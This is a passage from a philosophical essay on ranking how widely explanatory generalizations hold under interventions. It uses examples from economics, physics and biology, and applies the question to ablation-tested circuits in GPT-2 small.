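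An engineer could equally well describe the motor by the time it takes to turn once. Speeds from 1 to 10 turns a second correspond to times from 1 second down to 0.1, and speeds from 8 to 30 correspond to times from 0.125 seconds down to 0.033. On this scale the first range is about ten times as long as the second. It is also the longer one on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios:

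| Scale | Length of the range from 1 to 10 turns a second | Length of the range from 8 to 30 turns a second |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per second | 9 | 22 |
| Seconds per turn | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Natural logarithm of either | 2.30 | 1.32 |

The logarithmic scale has the advantage of giving the same answer whether we start from speeds or from times. But any range that reaches down to zero is infinitely long on this scale, and standing still is an ordinary state for a motor. For a motor that turns 0.08 times a second, a generalization that holds from 0 to 0.1 turns a second would therefore count as having a wider range than one that holds from 0.05 to 30.

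Changing the scale can reverse the ranking of any two intervals that overlap in this way. The two ranges share the speeds from 8 to 10, so the ranking depends on whether the stretch from 1 to 8 is longer than the stretch from 10 to 30. A suitable scale can make either stretch longer than the other while keeping all the speeds in order. If one interval contains another, no such scale can make the inner one longer.

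Popper reached a similar conclusion about testability. He thought that any numerical measure introduced to make all statements comparable must contain an arbitrary element that doesn't come from logic. In his example, a measure of how much a statement such as "All adult men are more than two feet high" forbids would have to depend on how we measure height.

Ranges over different variables may not share a unit. Suppose one generalization about the plant holds for any amount of water from 15 to 45 litres, with the fertilizer kept at 50 grams. Another holds for any amount of fertilizer from 0 to 60 grams, with the water kept at 20 litres. The ranges are 30 litres and 60 grams long, so their lengths can't be compared.

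We could convert both ranges into centimetres of plant height. With the earlier coefficients of half a centimetre per litre and a fifth of a centimetre per gram, the water range covers heights from 17.5 to 32.5 centimetres and the fertilizer range covers heights from 10 to 22. The water range is now wider, at 15 centimetres against 12. But the tallest plant is 1.86 times the height of the shortest in the water range and 2.2 times in the fertilizer range, so a comparison by ratio favours fertilizer. Converting to the outcome supplies a common unit but doesn't settle whether to compare the ranges by difference or by ratio.

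If both generalizations allow water and fertilizer to vary together, each range is a region of a plane, and we can compare the areas. Switching from grams to kilograms shrinks both areas by the same factor, so the ranking no longer depends on units, though it still depends on scale. But a range in which only the water can vary is a line, which has no area, so even the smallest region in which both can vary would count as larger than the longest line.

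Popper used this sort of difference to compare how testable theories are. Three points determine a circle, so it takes at least four observed positions of a planet to refute the hypothesis that its orbit is a circle, and at least five to refute the hypothesis that it is a parabola. Popper could therefore rank the circle hypothesis as easier to test, although inclusion could not rank the two. When two theories had the same dimension but inclusion ranked them, he followed inclusion because it was the more sensitive method.

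The analogue for explanations is the number of variables that can change independently while a generalization keeps holding. This count captures part of what Hitchcock and Woodward value, since it rises when a generalization makes a background condition an explicit variable. Used alone, though, it would rank a generalization that holds under tiny changes in three variables above one that holds under enormous changes in two. It also cannot rank ranges over the same variables, such as the two for the motor.

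One of Hitchcock and Woodward's suggestions leads to a case where ranges cannot be compared by volume at all. To make the plant equation less sensitive to the timing of the water, they propose replacing the season's total with a separate variable for each week. In a twenty-week season, a watering schedule then consists of twenty numbers, and a range is a region of a twenty-dimensional space. With daily figures, the space would have 140 dimensions. In the limit, a schedule is a function that gives the rate of watering at every moment, and an intervention replaces one function with another.

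No useful analogue of volume exists in a space of functions. Length, area and volume stay the same when we move a region without distorting it, and an analogue should too. Consider a ball of radius 1, meaning all the points within a distance of 1 from some centre. In *n* dimensions it has room for at least 2*n* separate balls of radius ¼, two along each axis, so at least four in a plane and six in ordinary space. A space of functions has infinitely many axes, so the ball has room for infinitely many smaller ones.

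These smaller balls must all have the same size, because each is a shifted copy of the others. If that size is more than zero, the large ball has infinite size. If it is zero, the whole space has size zero, because in the usual spaces of functions a countable list of small balls covers everything. The argument works for a ball of any radius, so every ball has size zero or infinity. There are other measures on spaces of functions, such as those that describe random paths, but they assign different sizes to a region and its shifted copies.

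### Giving every intervention the same probability

The size of a range could also be defined as the probability that it contains a randomly chosen intervention. If all four conditions of the grid are equally probable, A and B both get 75%. If P1 is split and the resulting conditions are again equally probable, A gets 83% and B gets 67%, so assigning equal probabilities has the same problem as counting kinds.

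Philosophers of biology have faced this choice when measuring causal specificity, which is how much control a cause gives over its effect. Specificity is a different property from the range of invariance, but measuring it also requires comparing many possible interventions. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, use information theory for this purpose, and they show that a variable's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. Lüchinger (2022), in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, gives one such measure:

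I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

E is the effect, C is the cause, and the hat means that someone has intervened on C. The entropy H(E) measures, in bits, how uncertain the value of E is, and H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the setting of C. If a light switch is equally likely to be in either of its two settings, the bulb is equally likely to be on or off, so H(E) is 1 bit. Knowing the setting removes all of that uncertainty, so the switch scores 1 bit.

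Lüchinger also imagines a switch with three settings: up and middle turn the bulb on, and down turns it off. He points out that this switch still gives maximal control over the bulb. But if the three settings are equally probable, the bulb is on two thirds of the time, and the score falls to 0.92 bits. With ten equally probable settings, nine of which turn the bulb on, it falls to 0.47 bits. Someone could produce the same drop without changing the wiring, by drawing lines on the switch plate that divide "up" into nine positions and counting each as a setting.

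The number of possible outcomes can distort equal probabilities in the same way. In *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, Janzing (2021) notes that giving equal probabilities to alternatives we have no reason to choose between produces paradoxical updates when the alternatives are combinations of a cause and an effect. Suppose a lamp has a two-way switch and ten possible states, one of which is dark. The switch is on in half of the twenty combinations. We then learn that the lamp is always dark when the switch is off, which leaves eleven combinations, ten of them with the switch on. Learning what the switch does has raised the probability that it is on from 50% to 91%.

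Lüchinger gives the cause's values the probabilities they had before the intervention instead of equal ones. Drawing lines on the switch plate then doesn't change the score, because the nine new positions share the probability that "up" had before. But the score now depends on people's habits. If the light in a corridor is on 99% of the time, its switch scores only 0.08 bits, although it controls the bulb perfectly. The convention would be awkward for explanatory depth, since it gives no weight to interventions that never happen. If no gardener has ever given the plant 40 litres, a correct prediction of what 40 litres would do would add nothing to a generalization's score.

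*Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* (2021) proposes two measures of invariance itself, but acknowledges that information theory is not well suited to ordered or quantitative variables. Entropy is calculated only from the probabilities of the values and ignores the distances between them, so missing the plant's height by a millimetre counts the same as missing it by a metre.

### Counting prompts

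Some of these difficulties don't arise for language models, because their inputs are discrete. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2 small has a list of 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 at a time, so it has a finite number of possible prompts, about 10⁴⁸¹⁴. Marcellesi's point about hand movements doesn't apply to these models. There are infinitely many ways to type "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but the model receives the same 14 tokens every time, and the typing affects its answer only through those tokens.

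Interventions on activations can also be finite in number. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) defines an intervention on a network as fixing some of its neurons at chosen values while the rest of the network runs as usual. The values can be any real numbers, but if we use only values that the neurons take on other inputs, as in resample ablation, the number of interventions is finite. Wang and colleagues' circuit leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's attention heads. Suppose there are *N* prompts of some length. If we choose one separately for each of those heads, and one for the model to complete, there are only *N*¹¹⁹ combinations.

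Marcellesi's argument applies again if interventions can set activations to arbitrary values. A network's output changes continuously with its activations, so a circuit that holds by some margin under one intervention also holds under infinitely many slightly different ones. Computers store each activation in a finite number of bits, so the number of possible interventions is finite in practice. Counting them would still be a mistake, because the count would depend on how computers store numbers, which has no bearing on how the model completes a sentence. The standard 32-bit format has about as many numbers between −1 and 1 as outside that interval, so a count would give the range from 0 to 1 about as much weight as the range from 1 to the format's maximum of roughly 10³⁸.

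Removing the limit on length makes the number of prompts infinite but still countable, so we can list them all, for example with shorter prompts first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. If we measure a range by the share of the list it covers, going further and further down, the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose that P1 and P2 each contain infinitely many prompts. If the list alternates between them, P1 prompts fill half the places. If it has two P1 prompts for every P2 prompt, they fill two thirds, even though the list contains exactly the same prompts.

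If we keep the length limit, these problems disappear and there is a definite count, but almost all the prompts it covers are gibberish. Even on the generous assumption that a thousand different tokens would make sense at each position in a prompt as long as the one about Mary, only about one in 10²⁴ of the possible 14-token prompts would make sense.

A circuit could therefore get the higher count without explaining anything that interests the researchers. Suppose that A reproduces the model's choice between the names on every sensible prompt in which one of two names occurs twice, and that B fails on all of them but does slightly better on strings of random tokens that happen to contain the names in the right pattern. Because such strings far outnumber sensible prompts, B has by far the wider range by this count, yet A is clearly the better explanation of how GPT-2 small completes sentences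 about Mary and John. Researchers can avoid this result by counting only prompts that somebody might write, or by giving common prompts more weight than rare ones, but then they have to defend their choice of weights.

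## Giving some interventions more weight than others

We can also compare two ranges that don't nest by asking which one covers the more important changes. This requires a weighting, a choice of how much each intervention counts. The idea comes from economics and is older than the philosophical debate about explanatory depth.

### Haavelmo's measure

Haavelmo, one of the founders of econometrics, introduced the example of the car in a 1944 monograph. In the passage Woodward quotes, Haavelmo imagines advising a man who knows nothing about cars, and wants to understand how they work, not to spend much effort measuring how the car's speed depends on the pedal. That relationship explains nothing about the car's inner mechanism, and it could break down whenever any working part changes. Haavelmo says it has very little autonomy. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a lot, because each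 describes how some parts of the car work regardless of what happens in the others.

He then defined autonomy formally. Let Ω be a class of possible structures of the economy, broad enough that one or another of them would roughly fit any situation we can practically conceive of. Let m be a monotone measure that gives each subclass of Ω a non-negative size and Ω itself a positive one. If ω(A) is the subclass of structures in which relationship A holds, then A is more autonomous the larger ω(A) is compared with Ω. We can write this as a ratio:

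autonomy of A = m(ω(A)) / m(Ω)

Because m is monotone, it is bound to agree with inclusion, but it leaves other pairs open. Suppose a car can be on a flat or a hilly road and have clean or dirty spark plugs, which makes four structures. One formula for its speed allows for the slope but assumes clean plugs. Another allows for the state of the plugs but assumes a flat road. Each formula holds in two of the four structures, and they share only the flat road with clean plugs. Two drivers might give the structures these weights:

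| Structure | Driver in a flat country who neglects the car | Driver in the Alps who has it serviced often |
|---|---|---|
| Flat road, clean plugs | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Flat road, dirty plugs | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Hilly road, clean plugs | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Hilly road, dirty plugs | 0.04 | 0.07 |

For the driver in the flat country, the slope formula has an autonomy of 0.56 and the plug formula 0.90. For the driver in the Alps, the slope formula has 0.90 and the plug formula 0.30.

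These weights are probabilities, which is one way to understand Haavelmo's description of m as a measure of "size", "importance" or "credibility". Woodward points out that Haavelmo did not explain how to determine m. The three words suggest different measures. For example, the driver in the flat country might care most about a single trip over a mountain pass, which would make the hilly structures important but improbable.

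Weighting interventions by probability alone also blurs Haavelmo's distinction between the autonomy of a relationship and its persistence. Persistence is how constant the relationship actually remains, which depends on the changes that happen to occur. Autonomy is how well it would hold under changes that could occur. Haavelmo expected the two to go together when economists look for relationships that hold under the most likely changes, but a relationship can persist for decades only because nothing has yet disturbed it.

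### Changes that a science treats as important

Woodward decides which changes are important by looking at what each science has discovered. He argues that researchers in any field especially want generalizations that hold under certain changes, and that they regard these generalizations as more fundamental. Which changes matter most depends on the subject. Researchers base their expectations on very general empirical findings about which relationships in their field have proved invariant and under what changes.

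In physics, the privileged changes include moving a whole system to another place, running the same process at a later time, rotating the system, and setting it in motion at a constant velocity. Physicists expect fundamental laws to stay the same under all of these changes, and call these requirements symmetries. Woodward stresses that physicists discovered empirically that laws with these symmetries exist. Discoveries can also remove a change from the list. Physicists long assumed that fundamental laws would also hold for the mirror image of any process, until Chien-Shiung Wu's experiment with radioactive cobalt, published in 1957, showed that beta decay violates this symmetry.

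Microeconomists often assume that people choose consistently and in their own material interest. Drugs and brain surgery can make selfish people generous or make people's preferences inconsistent, but this has mostly not troubled economists, because it is rare in the populations they study. They do want their generalizations to hold when people receive new information or when prices and incentives change. Many also think that only generalizations about individuals will hold under these changes, and therefore that no relationship between economy-wide quantities such as inflation and unemployment can be fundamental.

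Woodward's example is the Phillips curve. In many Western countries from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. According to some Keynesian models, this relationship would survive at least some government interventions, so a government could reduce unemployment by raising inflation. The economist Robert Lucas argued that the relationship would not survive them, because higher inflation reduces unemployment only if employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a favourable change in relative prices. For example, a baker might take a higher price for bread as a sign that people want more of it, and hire an assistant. Rational people will not keep making this mistake, and once they expect the higher inflation, unemployment returns to its old level.

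A simple equation with invented numbers shows how this works:

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, all in per cent. As long as people expect 2% inflation, the equation gives a Phillips curve, u = 6 − 0.5π. If the government raises inflation from 2% to 6%, this curve predicts that unemployment will fall from 5% to 3%, and at first it does. Once people expect 6%, the curve becomes u = 8 − 0.5π and unemployment returns to 5%.

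An all-out nuclear war or brain surgery on the whole American population would disrupt the Phillips curve, but Woodward argues that economists don't count these failures against it. They deny that the curve is fundamental because, if Lucas is right, it fails when people's information changes.

If we privilege some changes over others, we can rank some ranges that don't nest. One rule is to compare two ranges by inclusion on the privileged changes alone, and to consider the other changes only if the ranges cover the same privileged ones. This rule never ranks a range below one that it contains. On the grid of two prompt families and two kinds of ablation, privileging two of the four conditions raises the number of ranked pairs from 65 to 100 out of 120.

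The rule doesn't necessarily rank circuits A and B. A fails only under resample ablation on P2 prompts, and B fails only under resample ablation on P1 prompts. Privileging the two conditions with P1 prompts ranks A first, and privileging the two with P2 prompts ranks B first. Privileging either kind of ablation leaves the circuits incomparable. The rule also implies that no number of ordinary changes can outweigh a single privileged one, a stronger claim than any Woodward makes.

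The approach works best in a science with a long record. Physicists have centuries of evidence about which changes leave laws intact. Researchers have studied circuits in language models for only a few years, so they have much less evidence for deciding whether rewording a prompt is a more important change than switching from mean to resample ablation.

### Context, values and attention

Citing page 262 of Woodward's 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*, Marcellesi writes that the explanatory context determines how important an intervention is. "Context" probably means the discipline, though it could mean the interests of whoever is asking. Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, quotes the book's remark about partial ordering from pages 262–64, and it matches the 2000 paper word for word. In that paper, importance depends on the subject matter and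 on past discoveries. On the first reading, the Phillips curve doesn't become deeper when an economist loses interest in people's expectations.

Woodward returned to the question in an online symposium on his later book *Causation with a Human Face*. In his commentary, *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe (2021) asked which background changes people consider when they judge whether a causal relationship is invariant. In his example, Samantha lives in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Her genes give her dark skin, so she never learns to read. An intervention on her genes would have changed whether she can read, but only because of the racism.

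Knobe supposes that people think it 99% probable that such a society is racist. If they weighted changes by probability, it would hardly matter to them that the connection between genes and illiteracy would vanish without racism. Yet he expects them to deny that Samantha's genes are genuinely the cause. His explanation is that people more readily think of possibilities they consider good. In his work with colleagues, the probability that someone thinks of a possibility x is roughly proportional to

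F(x) · e^(V(x)/t)

F(x) is how frequent the person thinks x is, and V(x) is how valuable they think it would be. The larger the parameter t is, the less value matters. Suppose that racism has a value of 0 and its absence a value of 5t. The formula gives 0.99 for the racist society and 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48 for the one without racism, so people would think of the society without racism about 60% of the time, even though they consider it very improbable.

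The formula describes how people weight interventions, and it doesn't follow that they ought to weight them this way. Woodward agreed in his reply that moral norms, as well as probability, influence which changes people consider. He added that considerations specific to a discipline can matter in scientific cases. But he called it an "objective" matter whether a relationship is invariant under a given change. Moral values affect only which changes people pay attention to.

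He also noted that illiteracy would be highly heritable in Samantha's society. Heritability is roughly the share of a trait's variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. It would be close to 1 here because standard measures reflect the conditions that prevail and don't account for what would happen without racism. A weighting based only on probability has much the same defect.

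Thomas Blanchard raised a more basic doubt in *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021), asking whether judgments about what is normal could explain many of Woodward's cases without appeal to invariance. If so, the choice of which changes to consider would explain what Woodward attributes to range. Woodward thinks invariance matters as well, but concedes that the two influences can be hard to separate.

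Woodward's contribution to the symposium, *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, gives a reason for valuing invariance that may help in choosing weights. Shooting someone through the heart at close range would kill them in almost any weather and whatever their income, whereas the slightest wind can change where a sheet of paper dropped from a tall building lands. He argues that the relationship between shooting and death is more worth knowing because people can apply it in new situations and use it to control more. If this is why range matters, it makes sense to give most weight to the situations in which people expect to use a generalization, so the weights would depend partly on their plans.

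### Using the actual case

Under Hitchcock and Woodward's rule for ranges that don't nest, one generalization is better than another if it is more accurate where the ranges overlap, or if its range contains the actual values more centrally. They introduce the rule for ranges that are partly or totally disjoint, but it applies only if the actual values lie in both ranges. If the ranges are totally disjoint, at least one of the generalizations fails for the actual values and so doesn't explain the outcome.

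When the ranges do overlap, the two tests can disagree. Suppose a plant received 20 litres of water and we need to predict its height to within half a centimetre. One equation holds from 5 to 21 litres and is never wrong by more than 0.1 centimetres. Another holds from 12 to 30 litres, with errors of about 0.4 centimetres throughout. The first is more accurate in the overlap, but would fail if the plant received two more litres. The second would still hold if the amount changed by 8 litres in either direction. Hitchcock and Woodward join the tests with "or" and don't say which takes priority, so their rule doesn't rank the two equations.

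Accuracy is the less suitable of the two tests, because combining it with inclusion can produce a circle. Consider three equations for the same plant:

| Equation | Range | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| L | 15 to 25 litres | 0.1 cm |
| M | 10 to 30 litres | 0.4 cm |
| N | 18 to 40 litres | 0.2 cm |

M is deeper than L, because its range contains L's. L's range and N's only partly overlap, and L is more accurate, so the rule ranks L above N. It ranks N above M for the same reasons. These rankings form a cycle, which is impossible if all three comparisons concern depth. This supports Hitchcock and Woodward's other suggestion, that accuracy is a separate virtue.

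The test of squareness can avoid this problem if we measure how far X can move from its actual value in either direction before it leaves the range. This distance is 10 litres for M, 5 for L and 2 for N. It never shrinks when a range grows, so it can't contradict inclusion. Reading "squarely" to mean that the actual value lies near the middle of the range does contradict inclusion. For example, 20 litres is exactly in the middle of a range of 10 to 30 but not of a range of 10 to 60, which contains the smaller range.

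Measuring the distance to the edge still requires a choice of scale. If the actual value is 20 litres, the nearest edge of a range of 10 to 30 is 10 litres away, and the nearest edge of a range of 11 to 40 is only 9 litres away. But if we measure by ratios, the second range has more room. The smallest change that reaches an edge is multiplying the amount of water by 1.5 for the first range and dividing it by about 1.8 for the second.

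### The frozen water

Marcellesi argues that even if we agreed on which interventions are important, we would still get some rankings wrong. He compares two explanations of why a sample of water in a freezer is frozen rather than liquid. One cites the exact temperature, −17.3 °C, and a generalization that gives the state of the water at every temperature. The other cites only the fact that the temperature is below 0 °C. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, describe a case of this kind.

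Marcellesi thinks one generalization in his case is deeper because the cause it cites is proportional to the effect, a notion he takes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A proportional cause includes what the effect depends on and no unnecessary detail. For the water, the proportional cause is a temperature below 0 °C. Yet the rival generalization is invariant under interventions at least as important. Marcellesi considers the reply that the variety of interventions matters instead of their importance, and answers that the rival also does better on variety.

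How damaging this is depends on what counts as a different intervention. Both generalizations in the freezer example correctly predict that the ice melts if someone warms the freezer to 10 °C and stays frozen if she warms it only to −5 °C, so they hold under the same physical changes. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, warming the freezer to 5 °C and warming it to 10 °C should count as different interventions, like watering the plant evenly or all at once, even for a generalization that distinguishes only between temperatures above and below zero. The two generalizations then have equal ranges, and proportionality can decide between them. The exact-temperature generalization has the advantage only if we count questions about particular temperatures, such as "What if it had been 10 °C?", and insist that the cruder generalization can't be used to answer them.

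Marcellesi could reply that even a tie is a problem. He notes that Hitchcock and Woodward use "depth" and "goodness" as synonyms, so on their account explanations with equal ranges should be equally good, and these two don't seem to be. This is a fair objection to the claim that depth depends on range alone. Woodward defended proportionality as a norm for causal explanation in 2010, so he has reason to accept that something besides range matters. The objection shows that the result of weighting may need to be combined with other considerations, but not that weighting is the wrong way to compare ranges.

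### Relevance instead of range

Imbert rejects the depth thesis itself, and his example is two explanations that inclusion can't rank. Both explain Kepler's law of areas, according to which the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

One explanation uses angular momentum, which for a planet at position r from the sun and with momentum p is L = r × p. Newton's second law implies that

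dL/dt = r × F

where F is the total force on the planet. Gravity pulls the planet straight towards the sun, so F and r lie along the same line. Their vector product is then zero, and L is constant. The planet sweeps out area at a rate of |L| divided by twice its mass, so that rate is constant too.

The other explanation is Newton's geometrical one, which divides the orbit into short steps of equal duration. If no force acted, the planet would travel the same distance in a straight line in each step, and the triangles it swept out around the sun would have equal areas. The sun's pull shifts the end of each step parallel to the line between the sun and the planet's position at the start of the step. The new triangle has the same base and height as the old one, and therefore the same area, however far the pull shifts the planet. This argument requires only that a force change a planet's momentum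 along the direction of the force. It doesn't need the part of Newton's second law that fixes the size of the change.

The ranges of the two explanations overlap. The angular momentum explanation also covers forces that don't point at the sun, and gives the new rate at which the planet would sweep out area under them. The geometrical explanation shows that the law of areas would survive if the quantitative part of Newton's second law were false. Imbert concludes that neither explanation is deeper on Woodward's account. But he thinks the geometrical explanation is clearly better, because it leaves out facts that are irrelevant to the law of areas.

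He proposes to measure depth by what he calls strict invariance. An explanation's domain of strict invariance is the set of circumstances in which its premises hold, and in which it therefore shows that the outcome would be the same. The wider this domain, the deeper the explanation. Removing an irrelevant premise can only widen the domain, because the remaining premises are easier to satisfy. This gives the right result for Mr Jones and his birth control pills. There are more circumstances in which Mr Jones is a man than in which he is a man who takes the pill, so leaving out the pills improves the explanation.

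Imbert acknowledges that strict invariance can't be the only criterion, since every fact would then be its own best explanation, and that it is likely to give only a partial order. It ranks the two explanations of Kepler's law because the geometrical one has weaker premises, but it would not rank two explanations if each held in some circumstances where the other failed.

Imbert's criterion also tends to conflict with the depth thesis. A generalization that covers many different outcomes needs a lot of physical information, whereas an explanation scores higher on strict invariance the less information it uses. Imbert thinks that a wide range is more useful for controlling something, such as the path of a car, but that someone hoping to see the green flash that sometimes appears above the setting sun would do better to know which circumstances make no difference to it. He regards a wide range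 as useful but not essential. Even if he is right, the problem of ranking ranges remains wherever the aim is control.

### Breadth and guidance

Blanchard and colleagues argue that a related notion, stability, covers two different virtues. A causal claim is stable to the extent that it holds across background circumstances, which are those the claim doesn't specify. They accept that when two sets of circumstances overlap only partly, comparing stability may be impossible without a measure of the number and importance of the circumstances. They don't try to supply one, but their distinction between the two virtues helps to explain why people disagree about the weights.

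One claim is broader than another if it holds in every circumstance where the other does, and in some others. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, such as bungee-jumping. "The gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "The gene causes bungee-jumping", because it also holds for people who live too far from anywhere that offers bungee-jumping or can't afford it.

A claim is more guiding if it states the circumstances the relationship requires. High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease, whereas high-density cholesterol is largely harmless. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" therefore hold in the same cases, but only the second shows which patients are at risk. The claim about the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small would also be more guiding if it specified that only one of the two names appears twice.

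Blanchard and colleagues think that Hitchcock and Woodward's account captures guidance but can't accommodate breadth. Suppose Jane had a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Pregnancy can cause embolisms by causing thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, but thrombosis has other causes too. We can use an explanation that cites Jane's pregnancy to answer what would have happened had she not been pregnant, and one that cites her thrombosis to answer what would have happened without the clot. Neither set of questions contains the other, so Hitchcock and Woodward's account doesn't rank the explanations. The thrombosis explanation ranks higher on breadth, because thrombosis causes embolisms whether or not the patient is pregnant.

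Which virtue matters more can depend on the purpose. A researcher who wants to reduce embolisms in the general population needs the broad claim about thrombosis. Someone designing a test for pregnant women needs to know the circumstances in which pregnancy leads to embolisms.

Breadth and guidance can also conflict. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually works for patients with variant A of a gene. It cures some patients with variant B and makes others worse, and there is no manageable way to predict which patients it will cure. The claim that the treatment causes recovery is broader than the claim that it causes recovery in patients with variant A, but it gives less guidance.

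Suppose that of 100 patients, 60 have variant A and 40 have variant B. The treatment cures 55 of those with variant A and does nothing for the other 5. It cures 25 of those with variant B and makes 15 worse. A doctor who relied on the broad claim and treated everyone would cure 80 patients and harm 15. A doctor who relied on the guiding claim and treated only those with variant A would cure 55 and harm none. Treating everyone is better only if the 25 extra cures outweigh the 15 harms, so one harm must count for less than about 1.67 cures. Two doctors could agree on everything about the treatment and still disagree about how much a harm counts relative to a cure.

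### Conditions for a defensible weighting

If purposes can influence weights, depth depends on who is asking, but only in a limited sense. As Woodward replied to Knobe, people's values don't change which relationships hold under which changes. They also can't reverse the ranking of nested ranges, provided that every intervention has some positive weight. They matter only for the pairs that inclusion leaves unranked, and for those pairs we can say exactly what people disagree about. For circuits A and B, they disagree about which of the two resample conditions counts for more.

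The worry about abuse is more serious, because when two ranges don't nest, people can always find a weighting that favours the explanation they already prefer. Four conditions make such abuse harder.

Researchers should state the full weighting, including which interventions they list and how finely they divide them. Splitting one family of prompts in two can change a ranking, so "we weighted all conditions equally" is not a complete description.

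Researchers should fix the weighting before they see the results. A team that already knows circuit A fails only on P2 prompts under resample ablation can reduce the weight of that condition until A ranks first. Clinical researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance for a similar reason. Otherwise, they could choose whichever outcome made the treatment look best.

The reasons for the weighting should not depend on the explanation it favours. The symmetries of physics largely meet this condition, because physicists established them using many different laws and can then apply them to a new one. A defender of the Phillips curve who gave weight only to unexpected price rises would violate it, because the only reason to ignore expected price rises is that the curve breaks down under them. Weights based on past discoveries still favour theories that resemble earlier successes. A physicist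 in 1950 who insisted on mirror symmetry, for example, would have ranked the correct account of beta decay too low. But this bias reflects a whole field's expectations, and no one can adjust it to suit a particular result.

Finally, a weighting should never rank a range below one that it contains. Adding up non-negative weights always meets this condition, but some natural scores, such as the share of tests passed, do not. Suppose one team tests its circuit only under mean ablation, and it passes on both prompt families. Another team's circuit passes the same two tests and also passes under resample ablation on P1 prompts, but fails under resample ablation on P2 prompts. The first circuit scores 100% and the second 75%. If the first would have failed both resample tests, its range lies inside the second's, yet it ranks higher.

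Two weightings can meet all four conditions and still produce different rankings. One team might base its weights on the prompts customers sent to a chatbot last year, and another on the sentences in a collection of novels. If the chatbot prompts are mostly P1 and the sentences from novels are mostly P2, the teams would rank circuits A and B differently, though neither would have made a mistake.

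People who can't agree on numerical weights may still agree on an order of importance, which is sometimes enough to rank two ranges. Suppose that each intervention covered only by the second range can be paired with a different intervention, at least as important, that only the first covers. Then the first range has at least as much total weight under every weighting that respects the order. For example, suppose one generalization about consumers holds under changes in prices and in information, but fails when people take either of two rare drugs that alter their preferences. Another holds under both drugs, but fails under either of the other changes. Economists who consider each drug no more important than either of those changes must rank the first generalization at least as high as the second, whatever numbers they choose. If the second generalization also held under a third drug that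 disrupted the first, the pairing would fail, and the ranking would again depend on the numbers.

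## What a circuit's range consists of

Before researchers can weight the conditions in a circuit's range, they have to say what those conditions are. Two prompt families and two kinds of ablation made a convenient grid, but tests of real circuits differ in more ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they ablate parts of a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models:

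| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Size of the components | Layers, attention heads, single neurons |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, the value on another prompt, random noise |
| Position in the text | Every token, or only those where the circuit does not use the component |
| Direction | Remove information from a run on the original prompt, or restore it to a run on an altered one |
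| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices. Researchers also choose the prompts, a metric for comparing the circuit with the full model, and a tolerance.

The prompts and the details of the ablation describe what someone does to the network, so each combination of them is a condition that a circuit's range can include or exclude. The metric and the tolerance determine whether the circuit counts as holding under that condition.

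Changing the metric also changes the outcome the circuit has to explain. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" 2%, and a circuit gives them 35% and 1%. The logit difference is the same, about 3.56, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Comparing the whole probability distributions would show a large error, because the circuit has moved 36 percentage points of probability to other words. The depth thesis compares explanations of the same outcome, so two circuits need a common metric before their ranges can be ranked.

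Researchers want circuits to be small, so two circuits for the same task can each have the wider range on a different dimension. Suppose two teams limit their circuits to 26 heads, and every condition requires the same 20. One team searches with both orders of the names, but only under mean ablation. It fills its six remaining places with heads that matter when the sentence begins "John and Mary". The other team searches only with "Mary and John", but under both mean and zero ablation. It fills its six with heads that make the model expect a name at all, which zero ablation would otherwise prevent. The first circuit then fails under zero ablation, and the second fails when the sentence begins "John and Mary".

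Without a limit on size, no circuit could score higher than the whole network, which leaves no components to ablate and so matches itself in every test. But choosing the whole network as the circuit does not identify any components that could change without affecting the answer. Choosing a smaller circuit implies that more components could change in this way, so the explanation can fail in more ways.

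Size also complicates the comparison of two circuits under "the same" ablation, because testing a circuit means ablating the heads outside it. If circuit A has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and circuit B has 40, A's test ablates 118 heads and B's ablates 104. A cell such as "P1 prompts, mean ablation" therefore describes a kind of intervention, and the tests of A and B are different examples of it. Researchers could ablate only the heads outside both circuits, but then they wouldn't fully test either claim.

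### Is a new prompt a change to the same system?

Under Hitchcock and Woodward's distinction between range and scope, whether prompts belong to a circuit's range depends on what counts as the system. When a researcher replaces "John gave a drink to" with "Mary gave a drink to", GPT-2 small's input changes, but its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. The input is a variable of the network, just as the amount of water is a variable of the plant, so prompts belong to a circuit's range.

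Even if the system is a single run of the network, we can find out what the model would have preferred in that run, had it read a different sentence, by running the network again. Each prompt starts a new run, which may seem more like planting another seed than giving the same plant more water. But the network computes the same scores from the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the new run differs from the original only by the change we made. A gardener who wants to know what four more litres would have done has to look at another plant, which is never quite the same.

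The objection that a circuit claim doesn't apply to some prompts is harder to answer. The claim about indirect objects relates the model's preference to which of two names occurs twice. The prompt "The capital of France is" contains no names of people, so the claim makes no prediction about it, and counting that as a failure would be odd. If we added the heads that complete this prompt to the circuit, the enlarged circuit, like the joint law of falling bodies and gases, would cover more cases without explaining the original one any better.

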